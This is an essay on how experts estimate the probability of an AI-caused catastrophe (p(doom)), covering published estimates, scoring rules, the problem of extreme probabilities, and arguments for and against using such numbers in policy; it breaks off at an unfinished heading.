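# Very small and very large probabilities in judgements about AI catastrophe

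## What these probabilities are and why the extreme ones are hard to judge

Researchers, company heads and commentators often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, commonly called p(doom). Nearly all of these estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed such an event or has a tested model of how it would happen. Yet they now appear in newspapers and in arguments over what governments should do, and they differ greatly.

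### The spread of published estimates

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, stands near the bottom. He thinks any figure is a wild guess, but he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports. A French article of October 2026, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, places his probability close to zero. The economist Noah Smith did give a number in a debate of December 2025: 0.1%, according to Shapira, in *Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. By March 2026 Smith had multiplied it by ten, the occasion for a second conversation with Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

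In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, but he gave this as his personal view, not Anthropic's. He rates the risk from today's models as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. In October 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, gave a higher estimate of "more than 50% that we don't have a decade" in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* The list that Scribner compiled in September 2026 gives the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, as 99.99%, with no date for the catastrophe.

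### Different events, periods and conditions

Some of this spread arises because people are answering different questions. "Doom" means extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Headlines often set Dario Amodei's figure beside Hubinger's, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% in 2025 as the chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That includes many outcomes that people would survive. Shapira's list of topics describes Smith's main scenario as "much worse than COVID-19", which could also stop well short of extinction.

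The period a probability covers matters just as much. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, earlier gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a single decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. If the risk is the same every year, the newer estimate is higher than the older one, though the percentages alone might suggest that he had become less worried. Under that assumption, a probability P over thirty years is equivalent to 1 − (1 − P)^(1/3) over ten, so the older range is roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade.

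Periods also slip in the retelling. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly and a few lines later restates the claim as "by 2030". The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade". On the same assumption of even risk, 10% over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the slip more than doubles the claim. (Even risk is a device for comparison here. People who fear superhuman systems expect the danger to arrive with those systems, not in equal yearly instalments.)

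Then there are conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gives no polite percentage in the book he wrote with Soares. Their claim is that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. This is a probability close to 1, but a conditional one, and to compare it with Hubinger's figure one has to multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it)

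The formula leaves out catastrophes that weaker systems might cause. Someone can be nearly certain of the conditional claim and still give the event a much lower probability. If they give the second factor 95% and the first 40%, the result is 38%. International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Soares himself believes catastrophe is avoidable and wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems.

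Such differences do not explain all of the disagreement. Soares and Hubinger both speak of human extinction within ten years, yet Soares's floor is still five times Hubinger's. Some evidence also suggests that wording affects experts' answers less than one would expect. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned variants of its question, some with a hundred-year limit and some without. The variants drew similar answers, with a median of 5% for something like human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This may mean that respondents have stable views, but it may equally mean that they tend to answer "about 5%" whatever the period.

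### What kind of number this is

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a figure is "just giving you their gut feeling". According to Axios, people inside an AI laboratory may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Shendruk objects that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it sound scientific. The numbers do sound that way, but whether the lack of data makes them worthless depends on what one takes a probability to be.

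Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are credences, also called subjective probabilities. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something, such as a juror's 0.9 confidence that the defendant did it. Frequencies, by contrast, are calculated from counts. For example, the yearly chance of dying by lightning is the number of deaths recorded in a year divided by the population.

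Credences can still be good or bad, and one test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If rain falls on about ten of the hundred days to which a forecaster gave 10%, she is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster who repeats the yearly average every morning will pass it and tell nobody anything. Hence the use of scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. For N forecasts, let pᵢ be the stated probability and let oᵢ be 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

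Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

and the logarithmic score, here written as a penalty, is

Log = −(1/N) Σ [oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower scores are better under both rules. A forecast of 10% for rain scores 0.01 (Brier) and 0.11 (log) if the day stays dry, and 0.81 and 2.30 if it rains. Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is smallest when p = q.

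Credences often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among similar past cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal puts the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years at about 1 in 14,000. Such a figure is possible because there is a record of past eruptions. The set of cases one chooses to count is called the reference class. For Yellowstone, it might be the eruptions of that one volcano or those of all large volcanoes, and the two choices may give different base rates.

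The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of 50 pence.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and sometimes there are none that everyone can accept. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk, which can be measured, and uncertainty, which cannot. An insurer faces risk because it knows roughly how many houses in a town will burn, while an entrepreneur launching a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty. Planners now also use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. Engineers face deep uncertainty when they must set the height of a sea wall for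 the year 2100 and their climate models give different projections. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about whether AI catastrophe is also a case of deep uncertainty and, if so, whether a credence is any use.

### Why the ends of the scale are special

Probabilities of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point, but multiplying each by the same loss gives expected losses that differ by a factor of 100. Odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, show a similar gap at the top of the scale, where the odds for 99% and 99.99% differ by a factor of about 100.

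| Probability | Odds | Expected deaths, with 8 billion lives at stake | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 800,000 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 80 million | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7.92 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 7.999 billion | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

Odds also show how much evidence an extreme figure requires. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Going from 1% to 50% takes evidence with a ratio of 99. Going from 1% to 0.01% takes about equally strong evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/101. So a person who says "0.01%" when a colleague says "1%" is claiming to know much more than the colleague,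 though most people would hear both as "very unlikely". Yampolskiy's 99.99% likewise requires much stronger evidence than 99% would. The expected deaths are almost the same, but the chance of escape is a hundred times smaller. Craig Kaplan, an AI designer whose own figure is 10%, told Shapira that his planned networks of AI systems checking one another would bring it below 0.01%, which is more than a thousandfold reduction in a quantity that nobody can measure.

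The Brier and logarithmic scores differ greatly in how they penalize errors near 0 and 1. Suppose that the right probability is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.01%. Her expected Brier score worsens by about 0.0001, the same as if she had reported 51% for a fair coin. Her expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.036, compared with only 0.0002 for the coin. A tournament that uses the Brier score therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to distinguish carefully between 1% and 0.01%, while one that uses the logarithmic score gives them a strong reason. The logarithmic penalty is infinite for anyone who reports exactly 0 for an event that then happens. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, seven of 163 forecasters reported 0 for extinction by AI before 2100, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*.

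Estimates of very small probabilities can also be wrong by a very large factor, because they have no obvious lower bound. One in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion all feel like "hardly ever", and people can't tell them apart from ordinary experience. By contrast, someone guessing the population of Tanzania, in an example from titotal, knows that it is above ten thousand and well below 20 billion, which limits the error.

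The answer can then depend heavily on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up with respondents from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI, a drop by a factor of 600,000 in the AI estimate. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the two AI medians is wrong by a factor of more than 700. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to answer close to a number one has just seen, and points out that it may work in both directions. The lightning example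 may lower answers, while a percentage scale, on which people rarely use anything below 1, may keep them high.

Modesty can also mislead, because knowing little about an event is a poor reason to give it a probability as high as 5%. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't erupt in the next fifty years. The friend puts the chance of an eruption at 5%, which is about 700 times too high.

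People handle small probabilities badly even when they know them exactly. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered subjects either 5 Israeli pounds for certain or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000. The two options have the same expected value, but 72% took the gamble. When the choice was between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, 83% preferred the certain loss. In both cases people gave the remote outcome more weight than its probability warranted, which is roughly why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance. But Kahneman and Tversky also observed that people simplify a choice before they weigh it, sometimes by dropping very unlikely outcomes altogether. They concluded that behaviour near the ends of the probability scale is unstable, with people either ignoring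 a remote possibility or giving it too much weight.

In 1992 the two fitted a curve to such choices. For losses, the weight that a probability p carries in a decision is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

A 1% chance gets a weight of about 4% in people's decisions. Extended to 0.01%, well below the tested range, the curve gives a weight of about 0.17%, so a hundredfold difference in probability becomes roughly a 23-fold difference in weight. If anything like this holds for AI, a public that hears "one in ten thousand" will either ignore the risk or react as though it were many times larger.

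A good forecasting record is not enough to decide which extreme figures to believe. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about elections, wars and prices that resolved within a year or two, and forecasters mostly gave probabilities in the middle of the scale. If a forecaster correctly assigns a probability of 0.01% to each of ten thousand events, about one will happen, and few people answer even a thousand such questions in a lifetime.

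People who have thought about these probabilities draw four different conclusions about how to use them. Some hold that a rough number is still better than a vague word, and that forecasters should always give one. Others want governments to keep such numbers out of policy because they lack adequate support. Advocates of imprecise probability, who state beliefs as ranges, look for choices that remain reasonable across the whole range. And some philosophers and economists would discount tiny probabilities of enormous losses, so that the size of a remote disaster is not enough to make it outweigh everything else. These groups disagree about whether anyone can test calibration at the extremes, how much can be learned from tournaments and base rates about an event without precedent, how far a possible flaw in an argument limits the estimate it produces, and how often decisions depend on the number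 at all.

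## The case for always giving a number

Forecasters who want a number every time, even for human extinction, argue that the beliefs behind a rational person's choices must follow the rules of probability, whether or not she ever writes down a number. They also make the practical argument that information is lost when a probability is described in vague words instead of a number.

### Bets, preferences and coherence

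The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in work published in 1937, both tied belief to betting. A person's credence in rain tomorrow is the price, in pounds, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If that price is 60p, her credence is 0.6.

Such prices should follow the rules of probability, because a person whose prices break the rules can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are standing in an election. A voter prices a ticket that pays £1 if A wins at 30p, the same ticket on B at 25p, and one on "A or B" at 45p. A bookmaker sells her the tickets on A and B for 55p together and buys the "A or B" ticket from her for 45p. If A or B wins, she collects £1 on one ticket and pays out £1 on the ticket she sold, and if C wins, no ticket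 pays, so she loses 10p in every case. If she had priced "A or B" above 55p, the bookmaker could have made the opposite trades. She avoids a certain loss only by pricing it at 55p, the sum of her other two prices. This is the rule of probability for two events that can't both happen: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against anyone who breaks any of the rules, but not against someone who follows them all. Philosophers call credences coherent if they follow the rules, and probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes probabilism as not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy. Ramsey thought the lost 10p was only a symptom of the voter's inconsistency. The "A or B" ticket is worth exactly as much as the other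 two together, so she has put two prices on the same thing, and she would be just as inconsistent if she never met a bookmaker.

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from preferences instead of prices. He required a person to be able to rank any two acts, to prefer a to c if she prefers a to b and b to c, and to ignore, when comparing two acts, any circumstances in which they have the same result. He proved that anyone who meets these and a few further conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected value, with one definite probability for each event. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) describes these probabilities as implicit in the choices. We can find one by offering someone a choice between £100 if people land on Mars before 2050 and £100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If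 she prefers the Mars prize when 20 of the balls are red and the urn when 30 are, her probability for Mars is between 20% and 30%, even if she has never thought of a percentage.

Some philosophers dislike resting a claim about belief on money or preferences, so they argue for the same conclusion from accuracy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Her squared errors, which the Brier score is based on, add up to 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower those totals to 0.405 and 0.605. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever happens, and no coherent set has such a rival. The philosopher Corey Dethier considers this the best argument for probabilism, but the proof requires every possibility to obey classical logic, and he doubts that a concern for accuracy alone can justify that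 requirement.

### What words leave out

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their report gave it "a fair chance", by which its author, Brigadier General David Gray, meant "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Kennedy took the phrase to mean the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed.

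People often misunderstand each other when they describe probabilities in words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that when psychologists asked people what percentage "possible" stood for, the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning of a phrase also depends on the subject. To most people, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds higher than "a good chance" of rain. If two advisers agree that AI catastrophe is "unlikely", one may mean 10% and the other 40%, without either knowing that they disagree.

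Advocates of numbers add that people rely on probabilities even when they decline to state them. In an example from Höltgen, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. Carrying it is the better choice if the chance of rain exceeds 25%, so a person who leaves it at home acts as if the chance were lower. Friedman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to foreign policy, where nobody can sensibly support a risky operation without believing that it is likely enough to succeed. But an act shows only whether a person's probability is above or below a threshold, so someone who leaves the umbrella at home may think the chance of rain is 24% or 1%.

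Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in a number has any value, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave percentages in answer to 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

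The researchers then made the forecasts less precise, to imitate the language of intelligence reports. An analyst who writes only "we assess" divides the scale into two parts, likely and unlikely. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and official vocabularies running from "remote" to "almost certain" divide it into seven. The researchers moved each forecast to the midpoint of its part, so that on the three-part scale 90% became 83.3%, and calculated how much the Brier scores rose (a higher score is worse). The table gives the mean increase over the questions, with the median in brackets.

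| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three parts | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal parts | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven unequal parts (official US scale of 2015) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy, partly because their original scores were so good that a small error was large in proportion. If a superforecaster says 1%, the scale with seven equal parts changes her answer to about 7%. If the event does not happen, her Brier penalty is 0.005 instead of 0.0001, about fifty times as large. The official scale has narrow parts at both ends and reduced accuracy much less. For ordinary forecasters, seven well-chosen phrases with agreed meanings were nearly as good as percentages.

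In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, an Early Warning Project article about an earlier draft of the study, Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped forecasters most with very small probabilities. The published results support this for superforecasters. Rounding their forecasts between 0 and 14% worsened their Brier scores by 86% on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the low forecasts worsened the mean Brier score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median, and it improved both the mean and the median under the logarithmic score. Many ordinary forecasters seem to have given probabilities too close to 0.

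Even the superforecasters' result is weak evidence about extreme probabilities. On average, they could reliably use about eleven equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide. An ability to distinguish 1% from 10% would be enough to produce the gain at the low end, so the gain doesn't show that they could distinguish 1% from 0.01%. The forecasts also came an average of 76 days before a question closed, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe often cover decades.

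### Numbers for events that happen once

Many critics of p(doom) think that probability makes sense only for repeatable events, such as drawing balls from an urn. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) gives five arguments against this view. The first is that ordinary phrases are too coarse. It is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second is less likely because it would take new physics. One could invent a phrase for every degree of unlikelihood, but percentages already express these differences.

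Alexander responds to the charge of false precision by saying that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. Ordinary speech works the same way. Alexander answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. A listener who wants to know the evidence behind either answer has to ask. He also rejects the claim that people quote probabilities instead of reasoning. Reporting that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance tells people what an expert believes, and anyone who wants the reasons can read Bengio.

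Alexander's main argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better over the years than one who guessed. If someone still insists that 17% isn't really the probability of impeachment, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it the same way. In the same sense, he gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

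The argument for trusting Samotsvety's 17% is that the team has given many such numbers and checked them against events, but that record may not carry over to AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that p(doom) has no comparable predictions behind it, so even a superb record on elections is no evidence about it. That goes too far, since the habits that make someone good at forecasting elections may help elsewhere, but nobody has measured how much. Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but still thinks a probability is the best way to state a lightly held opinion.

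Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about AI should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something, for instance that most technologies don't destroy the world. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, hosts of the podcast Increments, attack the 50% figure in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. It is hard to defend, because an ignorant person could just as well divide the future into extinction by AI, extinction by something else, and survival, and give each a third. But Alexander's wider point doesn't depend on 50%. Someone who has reasons to call AI catastrophe improbable can be asked how improbable those reasons make it.

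Molly Hickman, writing as a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued that such numbers can be useful for policy, in response to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider them too unreliable for that. She thinks part of their value comes from seeing how a forecast changes over time. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on why there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

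Hickman wants people to say in advance what would change their minds about AI risk. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but who would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. A more worried person puts the existential risk at 10%, thinks the attack is 80% likely, and would barely change their estimate if it happened. The comparison shows where the two disagree. Hickman doesn't mention that it also shows the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe after it, is 1 in 100,000, so the overall risk can't be as low as one in a million. Nobody could have caught this mistake if the sceptic had said only "negligible, though a big cyberattack would worry me".

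Yudkowsky's essay "0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities" (2008) rules out both numbers, noting that a probability of 1, written as odds, would be infinity to 1. Under Bayes' rule, no finite amount of evidence can turn an ordinary credence into certainty, or change a credence of 0. Even so, 19% of the forecasts in the Good Judgment data were exactly 0 or 100%, and Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1% and 99% to avoid infinite penalties in the logarithmic scores. Mathematicians do need 0 and 1, if only for statements like "it will either rain or not", so Yudkowsky's advice is best read as a rule for beliefs about the world.

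In "When (Not) To Use Probabilities", another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also advises people not to turn a gut feeling into a number in most cases. Doing so may expose an inconsistency, but someone who says "one in a thousand" because it feels right shouldn't expect such things to happen once in a thousand times. He prefers numbers that come from a numerical procedure, and thinks that people without one may do better to act on the feeling directly. If Hinton is right that p(doom) figures are gut feelings, most of them are the kind of number Yudkowsky advises against.

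### One price, and a price for extinction

De Finetti's method assumes that a person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell, but many people have no such price. Someone unsure about the weather might pay up to 20p for the £1 ticket on rain but refuse to sell it for less than 40p, and her limits for the ticket on a dry day might be 60p and 80p. A bookmaker cannot guarantee that she loses money, because she would pay at most 80p for the pair, which returns £1, and would sell the pair for no less than £1.20. The Dutch book argument therefore gives her no reason to settle on one number.

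Defenders of single numbers reply that her caution can make her miss a certain profit. If someone offers her the rain ticket at 30p and later the dry ticket at 65p, she refuses both, though buying both would guarantee her 5p. She could avoid this by considering the offers together, but in practice the first may be gone before the second arrives. Savage's proof does not settle the dispute, because he assumes from the start that a person can rank any two acts. Daniel Ellsberg later described choices that appeal to many thoughtful people but that no single probability can explain.

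Betting on extinction poses a further difficulty, since nobody would be left to collect the winnings. One solution is for the doubter to pay first. A doubter gives a worrier £100 now, and the worrier repays £200 in ten years if people are still here. Without interest, the terms are fair at a 50% chance of extinction. But at 7% interest, £100 nearly doubles in ten years, and the probability of extinction at which the terms are fair drops below 2%. A worrier who accepts may therefore just want the cash. The accuracy argument avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to be paid.

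None of these arguments makes a number accurate. A person who gives AI catastrophe 99.99% and its absence 0.01% is coherent, and so is a person who swaps the two figures. Höltgen therefore puts calibration ahead of coherence. He proves that the policy with the higher expected value will actually do better in total if, in each set of events that matter equally to the person deciding, her probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. He thinks such calibration is too much to hope for when there are only a few decisions with very high stakes, though a good past record still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to rely on a forecast. People who favour numbers can accept all this. Coherence rules out some combinations of probabilities, like those of Hickman's sceptic, and people have to use evidence to choose among the rest.

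### Masrani and Chugg's objection

Masrani and Chugg deny that every belief has a probability, a premise Masrani calls "the credence assumption". They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them, and they defended this view in a debate with Shapira, in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*. Chugg accepts Bayes' theorem and questions only what people may apply it to. If a person has no credence in AI catastrophe, a Dutch book argument shows only what rules her credence would have to follow if she had one. *Re Longtermism* (2021) introduces Masrani's reply to Dutch book and accuracy arguments.

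In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani argues that a probability needs a data set behind it. He borrows Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. He thinks this rules out an unconditional estimate such as "10% for catastrophe from AI", because anyone who gives one is assigning probabilities to events they can't yet describe. He allows conditional predictions, of the form "if this happens, that will follow".

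But a forecaster can often say something about discoveries without knowing what they will be. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without being able to describe any of the inventions. The Good Judgment volunteers gave informative numbers on questions that nobody had chosen to suit statistical methods. Forecasts a few months ahead can therefore have some value even without a data set. Popper's argument is a stronger objection to forecasts a century ahead, because knowledge can change far more in that time.

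Masrani also argues that nobody can make every decision by maximizing expected value. To choose between tea and coffee this way, a person must first decide which consequences to list, how probable a burnt mouth is, and how much she would mind it. If she makes each of those decisions by the same method, she needs more lists and more probabilities, without end. Savage's defenders can answer that his theorem describes a pattern in a person's choices and doesn't require her to calculate anything, much as a cyclist keeps her balance without solving equations. This stops the regress, but then the probability only summarizes what she would choose anyway and can't help her decide. For that she needs a number based on evidence, and Masrani says she has no such number for AI catastrophe.

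Masrani's alternative, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, is to propose several courses of action, criticize them, and take the one that best survives. Mauricio, with whom he exchanged essays, objected that a second-best explanation may still warn of a danger worth guarding against. Masrani replied that explanations can't be combined, and that nobody improves physics by averaging quantum mechanics and general relativity. But an expected value averages the possible outcomes of an act, not the theories that predict them. If the best explanation of a wild mushroom's looks is that it is edible, and the second-best is that it is a death cap, a sensible person won't eat it. Masrani could reach the same verdict by criticism, since the mushroom might be deadly. Yet a supermarket mushroom might be deadly too, and to explain why she eats that one, the person has to judge poisoning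 less likely, which is a comparison of probabilities even if she gives no percentage.

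## The case for keeping these numbers out of policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two computer scientists Hickman was answering, make a narrower objection than Masrani's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they largely accept that people can put probabilities on one-off events. They don't mind forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic exercise or as a guide for companies and other private decision makers. They object when governments use these forecasts, because a government can limit people's freedom and should be able to explain why it does so.

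When Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on the BBC in September 2026, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the press for hardly asking where such figures come from. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined that question two years earlier and concluded that no known method could justify any of the figures then in circulation.

### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

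Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptical minister that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and they argue that all three fail for AI. He could point to similar cases in the past (induction), derive the figure from a theory of how the catastrophe would happen (deduction), or ask her to trust his judgement because it has been good before.

Motor insurers estimate risk by induction, counting past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough to set a premium. People have tried to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by counting extinct animal species, upheavals like the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these counts shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of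 it, which are the main unknowns. They admit that no event has a perfect reference class and that AI differs only in degree, but they think the difference is extreme.

Researchers can deduce the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls with size and extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, indicate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. If impacts of that energy come once in 500,000 years on average, the probability of one in the next century is about 1 in 5,000. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, whose computing power is uncertain. Even a correct estimate would not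 show whether people could control such an AI.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement. In the XPT, the most worried quarter of AI experts and the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction by AI that differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons contained little that an outsider could check. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor share Cosmos Institute's doubt that success in forecasting elections carries over to AI. Nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who said, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that ordinary scoring would need an impossibly large number of forecasts to detect a person who exaggerates only tiny risks.

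The alien comparison is a little unfair, since people who fear AI do give reasons. But those reasons rarely support a particular probability. An argument that companies may lose control of systems more capable than people can make catastrophe plausible without showing whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%. This is the most convincing part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and it applies even to people persuaded by the arguments for AI risk.

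### What a state owes the people it restricts

A government has to explain its laws, unlike someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby, because citizens can't ignore a law the way readers can ignore odds. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. The ban would hurt the businesses and researchers who use such models, and a government that imposed it should give them a better explanation than an expert estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

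This argument would apply even if the number were right. A forecaster with perfect intuition but no way of explaining it could make a fortune by betting, but would give a government no justification to offer the people it restricts. The argument also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor are relaxed about private use, since a person who acts on a hunch usually risks only their own money. AI companies are an awkward exception because, although a company like Anthropic is a private decision maker, its decisions endanger everyone if Hubinger's estimate is right.

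The same difficulty affects the principle itself. Reasonable people can reject both the belief that AI will kill everyone and the belief that it is safe enough to leave alone. If a state lets a company build a chemical plant, the neighbours can demand a justification, just as the company could if the state refused. One can answer that forbidding something is worse than failing to forbid it, but philosophers have long disputed this, and the neighbours may not agree.

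Narayanan and Kapoor do support using some forecasts in AI policy. They favour forecasts of milestones, such as test results or effects on employment, because the outcomes become known and forecasters can build a track record. Even then, the meaning of a forecast depends on how the question is worded. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think reveal little about what AI will do in the world. They also want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and praise the XPT for doing so. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that merely collect researchers' numbers.

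### Who makes the estimates

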